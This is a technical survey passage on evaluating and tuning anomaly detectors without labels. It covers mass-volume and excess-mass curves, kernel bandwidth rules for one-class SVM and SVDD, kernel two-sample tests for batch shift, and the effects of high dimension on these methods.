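Clémençon and Jakubowicz introduced the MV curve in 2013 and used it to build a detector. They estimated the smallest region at each of several masses fixed in advance and stacked these regions to form a score. They proved that the detector's MV curve approaches the optimum with an error of order n^(−1/4) for n reference points, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as much data. The result covers masses close to 1, where the boundary between normal inputs and anomalies usually lies, only if normal data stay within a bounded region.

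Goix and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to regions that are not nested. In one of their illustrations, three cells hold 10, 9 and 1 of twenty points. If the cells have volumes of 1, 3 and 1, the smallest region with 11 points is the first and third cells, while the smallest with 19 points is the first and second. But the regions defined by a score must each contain the one before, so the larger region has to include the third cell too, which makes it larger than necessary.

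Setting a penalty per unit of volume instead of a target mass avoids this. As the penalty falls, the cells enter in order of density, the first at 10 points per unit of volume, the second at 3 and the third at 1. Goix and colleagues prove that the best regions at successively lower penalties can always be chosen so that each contains the one before, without losing excess mass. Their detector's EM curve comes within order n^(−1/2) of the optimum, even if the data are unbounded. The proof assumes that the density is bounded and has no flat parts, and that the regions come from a family of limited complexity. If that family lacks the true level sets, the bound grows by the total difference between the density and its best approximation within the family.

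The two rates are not directly comparable because one concerns volume and the other mass minus a volume penalty. Where data are sparse, a small error in mass corresponds to a large error in volume, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the change of scale.

Goix and colleagues also tested their method on 100,000 simulated points from a heavy-tailed two-dimensional distribution, building the accepted regions from square cells. Narrow cells gave the best EM curve at high volume penalties, but at penalties near zero they overfitted isolated points. The best value of this hyperparameter, cell width, therefore depended on the range of penalties considered. An engineer who wants to accept 99% of inputs should not tune over penalties at which the best region holds only half of them.

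These results concern building a detector. In tuning, the candidate detectors already exist and the engineer needs to know how precisely their curves can be estimated. Clémençon and Thomas answer this question for any fixed detector. They replace Q with the observed shares in n reference points and prove that, if the scores are bounded and both their distribution and the volumes vary smoothly, the estimated curve converges to the true one at all masses up to 1 − ε. The errors become approximately Gaussian. At mass α, their standard error is

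MV′(α) · √(α(1 − α)/n)

where MV′ is the slope of the curve. On the optimal curve, the slope is one over the density at the edge of the accepted region, so estimation gets harder as the region extends into sparser space. With 500 points, the standard error of A's length is 0.13 at 90% mass and 0.31 at 99%. That is precise enough to distinguish A from B, but two neighbouring values of a kernel scale may well differ by less.

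The formula is of little use at the extreme end of the curve. A region that holds at least 99.9% of 500 points must hold all of them, since 499 is only 99.8%, so the most unusual point determines the last part of the curve.

Clémençon and Thomas also construct confidence bands for the whole curve. The Gaussian approximation depends on the unknown density of the scores, so they use a smoothed bootstrap. They draw n scores with replacement from the observed ones and add a little noise to each. They then compute the MV curve of the new sample and record its largest distance from a smoothed version of the original curve. After many repetitions, the 90th percentile of these distances gives the half-width of a 90% band. An ordinary bootstrap, which adds no noise, approximates quantiles poorly. Its error shrinks only as n^(−1/4), compared with (log n/n)^(2/5) for the smoothed version with a well-chosen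 amount of noise.

The example used 500 data points, 500 bootstrap samples and a million uniform points to estimate volumes. The band excluded masses below 5% and above 95%, so it missed about half the range that Goix uses to compare detectors. The theory also assumes that volumes are known exactly. Tuning adds another problem because the band is valid for a detector fixed beforehand. If an engineer tries thirty settings and keeps the one with the smallest area, that area will tend to underestimate the detector's true area and should be measured again on fresh data.

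### Calibrating a one-class SVM

Before the MV curve existed, researchers used support vector machines (SVMs) to find small regions of high mass. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006) reported that SVMs trained to separate two classes did this more reliably than the one-class SVM. Thomas and colleagues kept the one-class SVM but changed how its threshold and kernel scale are set.

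To obtain a region with 95% mass, users normally set ν, the limit on the share of training points outside the boundary, to 0.05. In a simulation with two Gaussian clusters, Thomas and colleagues found that no kernel scale approximated the smallest region with that mass well at this setting. They set ν to 0.4 instead and discarded the resulting boundary. The SVM's output still approximates the density in the sparse outer part of the data, so they kept it as a score and chose a new threshold using held-out points.

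Their procedure has five steps:

1. Split the reference data at random, with 80% for training and 20% held out.
2. Fit a one-class SVM on the training part for each candidate kernel scale.
3. For each of ten masses from 0.91 to 0.99, find the threshold at which the SVM accepts that share of the held-out points.
4. Estimate the volume of each accepted region with 10,000 uniform points from the smallest box around the data.
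5. Keep the kernel scale with the smallest area under the resulting MV curve, and use its threshold for 95% mass.

The held-out points prevent the procedure from choosing too small a kernel scale. A very small scale encloses each training point in its own tight region, so all the training data fit in almost no volume. But held-out points fall between these regions, and the procedure has to relax the threshold until the total volume is large to include them. A very large scale instead produces a smooth region that includes empty space between clusters.

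With 1,000 reference points, the held-out part has only 200, and two of them lie outside the region at 99% mass. The result can therefore depend on the split. To reduce this dependence, Thomas and colleagues repeat the first three steps on several splits. They subtract each SVM's threshold from its output, average the differences, and accept inputs whose average is positive (a higher output means a more normal input). They calculate the volumes and the area from this combined region.

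On the two clusters, they measured error as the volume where the estimated and true regions disagreed, divided by the volume of the true region. With 1,000 points and ten splits, their method had a lower error over a wide range of kernel scales than the standard one-class SVM had at its best scale. They then varied the sample size and averaged over 100 repetitions. They gave the standard SVM the kernel scale that minimised its true error, which no one could know in practice, while their method chose its scale from the MV curve. Their method still did better, and averaging three splits improved it further.

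In another simulation, they compared the method with a kernel density estimate on 500 points. The two performed similarly with two or three features, but the density estimate deteriorated faster as the number of features rose to eight. In the one example they show, the method also handled a reference sample with 5% uniform outliers better than the standard SVM did.

The real-data test used two features of the Boston housing dataset, the average number of rooms and the percentage of lower-status residents, for 506 areas. The method chose a kernel scale of 0.42 from thirty candidates between 0.01 and 4. The regions meant to hold 90% and 95% of the data held 91% and 95%. This is a weak check because the count includes points used to train the SVMs.

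The simulations support the new way of setting the threshold more clearly than the use of the MV curve as a tuning criterion. The comparisons with the standard SVM change ν, the threshold and the number of fits all at once. Thomas and colleagues do not compare the area with another rule for choosing the kernel scale of the same calibrated SVM. Their experiments also do not measure detection of labelled anomalies, so they show how well the method finds a small region, but not whether real anomalies fall outside it.

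### When anomalies lie close to normal data

*Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) later tested detectors on several kinds of real anomaly. It takes datasets with many classes, trains detectors on the largest class, and treats each remaining class as a separate kind of anomaly. It then measures how much performance drops when a detector and its hyperparameters are chosen using one kind of anomaly and tested on the others. The volume of the accepted region was the most stable selection measure, but it was hard to estimate when the datasets kept all their features.

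Some of that stability is automatic, because a measure that never uses the anomalies will choose the same detector whichever anomalies the tester has. This is an advantage over tuning on the wrong kind of anomaly, but it also means the measure can be wrong in the same way every time.

Goix found such an error on the wilt dataset, which concerns diseased trees in satellite images. He trained three detectors on data with all anomalies removed. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, had an AUROC of 0.698. An isolation forest, which scores points by how quickly random splits separate them from the rest, had 0.491, and the one-class SVM had 0.325. Ranking the detectors by the area under their EM curves reversed this order. The one-class SVM also had the best MV area, although it tended to rate diseased trees as more normal than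 the rest of the data. Goix suggests that the anomalies may form a cluster close to the normal data.

For example, suppose the OOD inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 1.85 and standard deviation 0.05. At 95% mass, detector A accepts everything from −1.96 to 1.96, including 98.6% of the OOD inputs. A lopsided detector that accepts everything from −2.5 to 1.71 also accepts 95% of the normal data, but it flags more than 99% of the OOD inputs, because nearly all of them fall in the narrow strip between 1.71 and 1.96. It still looks worse on the MV curve, because the extra space it accepts on the left makes its accepted region 4.21 long, against 3.92 for A.

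Anomalies inside the normal region cause an even larger error. Detector A has the lowest possible MV curve but almost always misranks the readings of a stuck sensor. If the reference data contain a tight cluster of anomalies, the cluster looks like a dense part of the normal region, and a detector can improve both its mass-volume and excess-mass curves by classifying the cluster as normal.

Volume gives equal weight to space near the normal data and space far from it, so more data or a better volume estimate would not correct these errors. A reference measure with most of its weight between 1.7 and 2 would favour the lopsided detector.

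## Choosing the kernel scale

Thomas and colleagues choose the kernel scale of a one-class SVM by measuring the volume of its accepted region, which is practical only with a few features. Most other rules use only the detector's boundary at each scale or the distances between reference points. These rules are based on the assumption that a good boundary follows the shape of the reference data closely and that unseen shifts fall outside it.

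### How the one-class SVM and SVDD work

Both detectors measure the similarity of two inputs with the Gaussian kernel

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2s²))

where s is the kernel scale. The similarity is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 at a distance of s and 0.01 at a distance of 3s. (Some papers write the exponent as −‖x − y‖²/σ², so their σ equals √2 · s.)

The kernel equals the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y), where φ maps inputs into a space with infinitely many dimensions. In that space, SVDD looks for a small sphere, with centre a and radius R, that holds most of the n reference points:

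minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The slack ξᵢ is positive if point i lies outside the sphere. The one-class SVM instead looks for a plane that separates most of the points from the origin, as far from the origin as possible:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ − b, subject to w · φ(xᵢ) ≥ b − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

With a Gaussian kernel, every φ(x) has length 1, and the two problems lead to the same calculation. Each reference point gets a weight αᵢ between 0 and 1/(νn). The weights add up to 1, and the detector chooses them to make the sum of αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs as small as possible. It then accepts a new input z if

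Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, z) ≥ b

so an input is normal if it is similar enough to the points that carry weight, which are the support vectors.

No weight can exceed 1/(νn), and every point outside the boundary has exactly this weight. Since the weights add up to 1, at most νn points can lie outside, and at least νn points must have nonzero weight, which makes them support vectors. With 1,000 reference points and ν = 0.05, the detector rejects at most 50 of them and has at least 50 support vectors.

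### Very small and very large scales

In the earlier example with reference points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, setting ν to 0.1 prevents the detector from rejecting any of them. As s approaches zero, the similarity between different points also approaches zero, and the kernel matrix, which lists K for every pair, approaches the identity matrix. The sum to minimise is then Σαᵢ², so every point gets weight 1/5 and lies exactly on the boundary. The accepted region shrinks to the five points themselves, and any new input that differs from all of them raises an alarm.

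As s grows, K(x, y) approaches 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2s²), and SVDD finds nearly the smallest ordinary sphere around the data. In one dimension, that sphere is the interval from 0 to 10. At s = 5, SVDD already puts weight ½ on 0 and ½ on 10, and the detector accepts everything between them, including 6.

At s = 1.5, the support vectors are 0, 3 and 10. The detector accepts the interval from 0 to 3, the point 10, and almost nothing else. At s = 1, all five points are support vectors again. The detector accepts everything from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, but narrowly rejects 1.5.

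### Why held-out normal data are not enough

Theissler and Dear (2013), in *Autonomously Determining the Parameters for SVDD with RBF Kernel*, explain why choosing the kernel scale with the fewest errors on held-out data fails when all the data is normal. Every error on normal data is a false alarm, so a detector that accepts everything gets a perfect result even though it misses every anomaly.

The five points show the bias. Suppose we leave out each point in turn, fit the detector on the other four, and check whether it accepts the missing one. It rejects all five points at s = 0.5, three at s = 1.77, and only the two end points, 0 and 10, at s = 5. The procedure therefore selects s = 5, although that detector accepts the entire gap between 3 and 10.

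Density estimation avoids this problem because a density must integrate to 1. A kernel that is too wide spreads probability over empty space and lowers the density at held-out points. When ν = 1, every weight in the one-class SVM must be 1/n, so the detector's score is an ordinary kernel density estimate, up to a constant. *LOSDD* (2022) uses this relation to borrow scale rules from density estimation. The relation weakens when ν is small, because most points then have zero weight.

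### Rules based on distances

The median heuristic sets the scale from the median distance between pairs of reference points. In the version that Aggarwal's textbook recommends for SVDD,

s = median ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ / √2

which gives a typical pair a similarity of 0.37. Most similarities then stay away from both 0 and 1.

Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues (2017), in *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection*, start from the small-scale limit instead. A kernel matrix close to the identity means severe overfitting, so they require the sum of squares of the entries of K − I to be at least δ² times that of I, where δ is a small tolerance. Since I has n ones on its diagonal, the condition is

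2 Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/s²) ≥ δ²n, with the sum over pairs i < j

An arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, so the average of these exponentials is at least exp(−D²/s²), where D² is the mean squared distance between pairs. The condition therefore holds whenever

s ≥ √( D² / ln((n − 1)/δ²) )

The mean criterion uses the right-hand side as the scale. D² is 2n/(n − 1) times the sum of the feature variances, so computing it takes only one pass over the data. The median criterion replaces D² with the squared median distance.

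The derivation guarantees only that the matrix differs from the identity by the chosen tolerance, δ. It doesn't show that the smallest scale that passes is a good one, and δ is itself a hyperparameter. Chaudhuri and colleagues set it to √2 × 10⁻⁶ because that worked in most of their trials. The scale s changes slowly with δ. With 2,000 points, making δ a thousand times larger raises s by only 29%. For the same data, the median heuristic gives a scale about four times that of the median criterion.

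Liao, Kakde and colleagues (2018) remove the need to choose δ in *A New Bandwidth Selection Criterion for Using SVDD to Analyze Hyperspectral Data*. They write the scale as D times a factor that depends on n and δ, and pick the δ at which the slope of this factor is 1. This modified mean criterion is based on trials with several datasets, and they leave its interpretation to future work.

Other rules choose the scale at which the kernel matrix best separates near pairs from distant ones. The coefficient-of-variation rule maximises the variance of the off-diagonal entries divided by their mean. The distance-to-farthest-neighbour rule maximises the average of each point's similarity to its nearest neighbour minus its similarity to its farthest neighbour. Both similarities are near 0 at very small scales and near 1 at very large scales, so the best scale lies in between.

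### Rules based on the fitted boundary

Kakde, Chaudhuri and colleagues fit SVDD at many scales s and record V(s) = 1 − Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), where the α minimise the sum (*Peak Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description*, 2016). As s grows, V falls, at first at an increasing rate. The peak criterion picks the scale where that rate stops increasing, which is the first zero of V's second derivative.

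The evidence for this rule comes from plots. On 267 points arranged in a banana shape, every point was a support vector at s = 0.1. From 0.4 to 1.1, the boundary followed the banana, and the number of support vectors fell from 86 to 30. Above 5, only three remained. The second derivative was close to zero from 0.5 to 0.85, within the range where the boundary followed the banana. The rule is slow and sensitive to the spacing of the candidate scales because it needs a second derivative computed from repeated numerical fits.

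The trace criterion avoids fitting SVDD. In *The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description*, Chaudhuri, Sadek and colleagues (2018) place r landmark points at the centres of r clusters, usually with r = 5. They then ask how well combinations of the mapped landmarks φ(z₁), …, φ(zᵣ) can reproduce each mapped reference point. If k(x) is the list of similarities between x and the landmarks and U is the kernel matrix of the landmarks, the share of φ(x) they reproduce is

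ψ(x, s) = k(x)ᵀ U⁻¹ k(x)

and g(s) is its average over the reference data. At tiny scales the landmarks reproduce almost nothing, and at large scales almost everything. The criterion chooses the scale at which g rises fastest. As with the peak criterion, the link between this turning point and a good boundary is empirical.

A more direct approach uses distances from the boundary. A good boundary should run close to points at the edge of the data and stay far from points in the interior, so one rule fits the detector at each scale s and picks the scale that maximises the difference between the interior points' distances and the edge points' distances. When s is tiny, interior points also lie on the boundary and the difference disappears. When s is large, the boundary bulges away from the edge points wherever the data are not round. To use this rule, the engineer first has to decide which points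 are at the edge.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Hyperparameter Selection of One-class Support Vector Machine by Self-adaptive Data Shifting*, use the edge to make test points. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the edge points from the positions of their nearest neighbours, and estimate which direction points outward.
2. Move each edge point a little way outward to make an artificial anomaly.
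3. Move each reference point towards denser data to make an artificial normal point.
4. Fit the detector at each candidate scale and keep the scale with the fewest errors on both kinds of artificial point.

The artificial anomalies penalise a loose boundary, which held-out normal data can't do. Using them also assumes that the detector should start flagging inputs just beyond the data.

### The rules on five points

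These are the scales that seven of the rules choose for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, together with the region that SVDD then accepts at ν = 0.1:

| Rule | Scale s | Accepted region |
|---|---|---|
| Median criterion | 0.47 | small pieces near 0 to 3, and 10 |
| Peak criterion | 0.54 | 0 to 1, 2 to 3, and 10 |
| Mean criterion | 1.05 | 0 to 1, 2 to 3, and 10 |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.29 | 0 to 1, 2 to 3, and 10 |
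| Median heuristic | 1.77 | 0 to 3, and 10 |
| Modified mean criterion | 2.06 | 0 to 3, and 10 |
| Farthest neighbour | 3.03 | 0 to 3, and 9.2 to 10 |

The mean criterion averages the squared distances, which are 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 9, 49, 64, 81 and 100, to get 31.4. Dividing by ln(4/δ²) = 28.3 and taking the square root gives a kernel scale of 1.05. The median heuristic divides the median distance, 2.5, by √2 to get a scale of 1.77.

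Five points are far fewer than anyone would use, but the sixfold spread also shows how differently the rules respond to one distant point. The four pairs that include 10 contribute 294 of the 314 units of squared distance. Without the 10, the mean criterion falls from 1.05 to 0.34, while the median criterion falls only from 0.47 to 0.28. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn about this problem of skewed distances. Clusters cause it too, because distances within a cluster are shorter than distances between clusters, and the overall mean or median may not be typical of either.

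### What the comparisons found

Most of the published comparisons come from one group at the software company SAS, which developed the mean, peak, modified mean and trace criteria. In two dimensions, the group judged by eye whether the boundary matched the data. In its 2017 paper, the median heuristic did badly on all five shapes. In its 2018 paper on the trace criterion, the group used a dataset of four clusters, two of them close together. The peak criterion, the trace criterion and data shifting kept all four separate, while the other three rules merged the close pair. On two rings and a disc, only the peak and trace criteria gave good boundaries. The coefficient of variation gave a scale so small that the detector accepted no points in the test grid.

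The comparison by Kakde and colleagues also includes a rule based on the maximum distance between two points. It chose a scale of 46 for the banana data set, where good scales were near 1. The formula in their paper squares the distance. Without the squaring, the rule would give about 4.4, which is still too large but much closer.

For data with more features, the group used labels to compute F1, which is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives. The Shuttle data have nine sensor readings per record, and the Tennessee Eastman data come from a simulated chemical plant with 41 variables and 20 kinds of fault. Chaudhuri and colleagues reported these results in 2018:

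| Rule | Shuttle: scale | Shuttle: F1 | Tennessee: scale | Tennessee: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scale, chosen with labels | 17.0 | 0.96 | 12.25 | 0.18 |
| Modified mean criterion | 17.2 | 0.96 | 11.4 | 0.18 |
| Trace criterion | 13.1 | 0.96 | 11.2 | 0.18 |
| Self-adaptive data shifting | 14.1 | 0.95 | 14.1 | 0.18 |
| Coefficient of variation | 9.2 | 0.93 | 7.3 | 0.15 |
| Farthest neighbour | 225 | 0.91 | 24.1 | 0.17 |
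| Peak criterion | 5.0 | 0.81 | 7.0 | 0.15 |

These scores are less impressive than they look because the papers appear to count normal inputs as the positive class. About 79% of the Shuttle test records are normal, so a detector that accepts everything would have an F1 of 0.88. The peak criterion scored lower than that. On a network-intrusion dataset in the 2017 paper, the best F1 at any scale was 0.95, the same as accepting everything would score. On Tennessee Eastman, even the best scale reached only 0.18, so the result is little help in choosing between the rules.

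The same rule can also give different answers on the same data. In 2016, Kakde and colleagues reported that with 2,000 training records from Shuttle, the peak criterion gave scales from 14 to 18, a range that contains the best one. In a study two years later, it gave 5.0 with the same number of records. On Tennessee Eastman, it gave 16–21 with 200 training records in the first study and 7.0 in the second. The numerical derivative is a likely cause of the Shuttle difference, though neither paper tests this.

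In simulations where the true region was a sphere or cube with 5 to 40 dimensions, the trace criterion stayed accurate and fast. The modified mean criterion deteriorated quickly as the number of dimensions grew, which has to do with how distances concentrate. The coefficient of variation often failed to yield a scale when the data formed several separate spheres.

Data shifting returned no scale above 25 dimensions. Chaudhuri and colleagues blame its coarse grid, in which each candidate is ten times the last. They list the candidates as √2 times powers of ten, none of which falls between 0.6 and 1, where the good scales lay. But they also state that Wang's parameter σ equals √2 · s, which would make the candidates powers of ten divided by √2. One of these is 0.71, inside the good range. The failure may therefore come from a conversion error rather than the method.

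The ranking also changes from one satellite or aerial image to another. Liao and colleagues fitted one SVDD to each type of land cover and measured the share of pixels labelled correctly. On an image of Botswana, using the square root of the summed variances as the scale gave 84.6%, compared with 80.2% for the mean criterion. On an image of Indiana farmland, it gave 38.2%, compared with 53.0% for the mean criterion. The modified mean criterion was best on the Indiana image, at 56.2%, and practically tied with the peak criterion on the Botswana image.

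For a third image, of the Kennedy Space Center, cleaning the data mattered far more than the choice of criterion. The image contained saturated readings above 65,500, while normal readings stayed below 1,245. Replacing the saturated readings with zero raised the modified mean criterion's accuracy from 48.4% to 84.6%. With them left in, the peak criterion's accuracy ranged from 28% to 83% over five random splits.

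Burnaev and colleagues provide a comparison from outside the SAS group. On their synthetic mixture, a range of scales gave nearly the same true error, so a rule only had to choose a scale within that range. The coefficient-of-variation rule had a clear optimum, but it was biased away from the best scale. Another rule matches the share of support vectors to ν by minimising (ν − share)². This quantity was nearly flat over a much wider range than the true error, so the rule could not exclude some bad scales. Both rules also did worse than the density-level risk on the 96 datasets with uniform anomalies, which had 5 to 1,909 features. Burnaev and colleagues report the results only as curves of how often each method came close to the best, so it's hard to tell how much the methods differed in accuracy.

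Engineers could also average over many scales instead of relying on one. In *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control via kernel parameter uncertainty propagation*, Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2026) choose a first scale by a rule, then draw many plausible scales around it and average the resulting alarm scores. They monitor the Tennessee Eastman process with kernel principal component analysis and report that averaging often detected faults better than the first scale alone. In the version without labels, however, they use the first detector's alarms as labels to judge which scales are plausible, so a bad first scale can lead to bad scales in the average.

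### Testing whether a batch has shifted

A detector judges one input at a time. An engineer may instead want to know whether a whole batch comes from a different distribution than the reference data. Kernel two-sample tests answer this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which also depends on the kernel scale. If X and X′ are independent reference inputs and Y and Y′ are independent inputs from the batch,

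MMD² = E K(X, X′) + E K(Y, Y′) − 2 E K(X, Y)

The maximum mean discrepancy compares similarity within two groups with similarity between them. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution.

To decide whether an MMD estimate is large enough to indicate a shift, the engineer pools the two samples, shuffles the labels that mark which sample each input came from, and recomputes the MMD. The engineer repeats this a few thousand times and reports a shift if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. If the distribution hasn't changed, the original labels are equivalent to another random shuffle, so the false alarm rate is at most about 5% at any fixed scale.

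The scale still determines which shifts the test can detect. Suppose the reference data follow N(0,1), and both samples have 500 inputs. In one shift, the mean rises by 0.2. In the other, a sensor starts to favour multiples of 0.5, so the density gains ripples that raise and lower it by up to half. The median distance between two inputs is 0.95. The table divides each MMD² by the standard deviation that its estimate would have if nothing had changed:

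| Kernel scale | Mean rises by 0.2 | Ripples every 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (median distance) | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| 0.06 | 0.9 | 4.2 |

When the scale is set to the median distance, the kernel averages over several ripples and their effect cancels. A scale of 0.06 resolves the ripples, but each input then has few neighbours and noise hides the small change in the mean. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) uses a benchmark with the same difficulty, in which the distributions differ on a much smaller scale than the overall spread of the data. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) suggests that the heuristic often gives too large a scale when the distributions are not well separated.

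An engineer can't simply choose the scale with the highest MMD², because, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes, the values are not comparable across kernels. A better target is power, the probability that the test detects a shift. If σ measures the spread of the estimate under the shift and c is the test's cut-off, the power with n inputs in each sample is approximately

Φ( √n · MMD²/σ − c/(√n · σ) )

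For large n the first term dominates, so *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) recommends the kernel that maximises MMD²/σ, with a small constant added to the estimated σ for stability. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same principle to train a neural network that forms part of the kernel.

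This solves the tuning problem more directly than any rule for SVDD can, because the unlabelled batch already contains the shift if there is one. But choosing the scale and testing on the same data would produce too many false alarms, since the search finds whichever scale makes random differences look largest. So the engineer has to choose the scale on one part of the data and run the test on the rest. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) points out that the chosen kernel overfits if the first part has too few inputs, and that inputs used there are no longer available for the test.

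### Using many scales at once

Aggregated tests use all the data and don't require choosing a single scale. Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, run an MMD test at each of many scales and report a shift if any of them rejects. Ten separate tests at the 5% level could together raise a false alarm far more than 5% of the time, so each needs a stricter cut-off. The method repeatedly shuffles the data and searches for the most lenient cut-offs at which no more than 5% of the shuffled datasets are rejected at one or more scales. Schrab and colleagues prove that this controls the false-alarm rate at every sample size.

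In the example above, such a test could use both 0.06 and 0.95. Even if each had only half of the 5% allowance, signals of 4.2 and 4.9 standard deviations would usually exceed the cut-offs, so the test would usually detect either shift.

Testing several scales together has lower power than a single test at the right scale. To gauge the loss roughly, suppose the estimates were Gaussian and a shift moved one of them by 2.5 standard deviations. A single test of that estimate at the 5% level would detect the shift 80% of the time. If ten scales shared the 5% equally, the same test would run at the 0.5% level and detect the shift only 47% of the time. The real loss is usually smaller, because tests at neighbouring scales tend to reject the same datasets and shuffling accounts for this overlap.

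In theory, the aggregated test's loss is small compared with the risk of a bad scale. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) proves that its version of the MMD test can detect the smallest detectable differences between smooth densities if the scale shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d + 4β)), where d is the number of features and β measures smoothness. In practice, β is unknown. With one feature, a hundred times more data requires a scale 6.3 times smaller if β = 1, but only 2.8 times smaller if β = 2. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) notes that the aggregated test adapts to the unknown smoothness with a loss of an iterated logarithm, log log n, which is 1.8 for 500 inputs and 2.6 for a million.

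Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023) combine the scales into one statistic, a soft maximum of the normalised MMD values, and calibrate it by shuffling. The soft maximum gives most weight to the largest values, but several moderately large ones can together raise it too. In *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025), combining several kernels could raise power considerably, but a mixture of a Gaussian and a Laplace kernel, both at the median distance, gave no such improvement.

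A batch test doesn't identify which inputs are shifted, and it needs enough shifted inputs to detect a shift at all. If a share ε of the batch is shifted, MMD² is ε² times its value for a fully shifted batch, so detecting rare shifts requires a much larger batch.

An engineer could apply the same idea to single inputs by fitting SVDD at several scales and setting the thresholds on held-out normal data so that only 5% of those inputs raise an alarm at one or more scales. With the five reference points, a detector at s = 1 would flag the input 6 even though one at s = 5 accepts it. But each added scale uses up part of the false-alarm allowance, and no set of scales helps if the shifted inputs lie in the middle of the normal data.

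## What high dimension does to these criteria

Most of the criteria described so far measure volumes or distances, and researchers tested them mainly on data with few features. An image or a text embedding has hundreds or thousands of features. With that many, uniform sampling can no longer estimate the volume a detector accepts, and most pairs of inputs are about equally far apart.

### Volumes too small to sample

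Suppose the normal data fill a ball that just touches the sides of a box. The ball's share of the box shrinks rapidly as the number of dimensions grows:

| Dimensions | Share of the box inside the ball | Uniform points per hit, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 16% | 6 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 400 |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | 41 million |

If the box runs from −1 to 1 in every direction, a point lies in the ball when its squared coordinates add up to at most 1. The square of a uniformly distributed coordinate averages 1/3, so in 20 dimensions the sum is usually near 6.7, and nearly every point falls outside the ball, towards the corners.

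Thomas and colleagues used 10,000 uniform points to estimate volumes. About 25 of them would land in the ball in ten dimensions, and almost certainly none in 20. Even a region with 400 times the ball's volume would contain none of them in 20 dimensions nine times out of ten, so we can't tell a tight detector from a loose one when the estimate is zero. The density-level risk is then just the false-positive rate, which favours loose detectors, as held-out normal data do on their own.

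Estimating the ball's volume to within 10% would take about 4 billion points. Goix warns that people who test detectors on uniform artificial outliers often use far too few of them, which makes the detectors look better than they are.

Even exact volumes would be hard to interpret. Stretching a region by 10% in every direction multiplies its volume by 1.6 in five dimensions, by 6.7 in 20, and by about 6 × 10³¹ in 768.

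### Distances that are nearly equal

Text embeddings often have 768 features. If the features are independent with variance 1, the squared distance between two inputs is a sum of 768 terms that average 2 each. The sum is close to 1,536, so the distance is close to 39. For Gaussian features, the standard deviation of the distance is only about 1.

At the scale that the median heuristic chooses, 95% of pairs then have a similarity between 0.33 and 0.41, so the kernel barely distinguishes near pairs from distant ones. With one feature, the range is 0.00002 to 0.998.

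A smaller scale causes the opposite problem. For 2,000 such inputs, the mean criterion gives a scale of 6.7, at which a typical pair has a similarity of 3 × 10⁻⁸. The closest of the two million pairs has a similarity of only about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The kernel matrix is nearly the identity, and a one-class SVM with small ν would flag almost every new input, normal or not.

Irrelevant features can also hide a shift. Detector A, extended to 768 independent N(0,1) features, scores an input by its distance from the centre. If a shift adds 3 to one feature and leaves the other 767 alone, A's AUROC falls from 0.967 with a single feature to 0.56 with all 768, because random variation in the other features makes the change hard to detect. A's mass-volume (MV) curve is still the lowest possible.

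More features help if the shift affects all of them. A's AUROC is only 0.515 when the variance of a single feature rises by 10%, but 0.91 when the variance of all 768 features rises by that much.

Independent features are close to the worst case. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) estimates the intrinsic dimension of several datasets, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary locally. Its estimate for 512-feature embeddings of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, is 23. If those embeddings behaved like 23 independent features, 95% of similarities at the median scale would lie between 0.18 and 0.59. That is enough variation for a kernel to distinguish near points from distant ones, although such estimates tend to be too low when the true dimension is large.

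### Scoring on random groups of features

Goix proposed a way to use excess-mass (EM) and MV curves on data with many features:

1. Pick five features at random.
2. Retrain the detection algorithm on those features alone.
3. Compute the area under its EM or MV curve, which requires volumes in only five dimensions.
4. Repeat this for 50 random groups and average the areas.

He tested the criteria on three algorithms, the one-class SVM, the isolation forest and the local outlier factor, using 12 datasets with 3 to 164 features. For five of the datasets, he estimated volumes directly. He restricts this method to fewer than eight features, although he lists one of the five, on diabetes, with eight. For the other seven datasets, he used random groups of features.

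Goix compared three algorithms in pairs on 12 datasets, which gives 36 comparisons. For each, he checked whether the algorithm that scored better on the unlabelled criterion also had the better AUROC. He made the same check with the area under the precision-recall (PR) curve, which plots the share of alarms that are genuine against the detection rate. He ran everything twice, once with clean training data and once with training data containing up to 10% anomalies.

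| Comparison | EM agrees | MV agrees |
|---|---|---|
| With AUROC, clean training data | 28 of 36 (78%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Where AUROC and PR agree, clean training data | 27 of 33 (82%) | 25 of 33 (76%) |
| With AUROC, contaminated training data | 26 of 36 (72%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Where AUROC and PR agree, contaminated training data | 24 of 31 (77%) | 24 of 31 (77%) |

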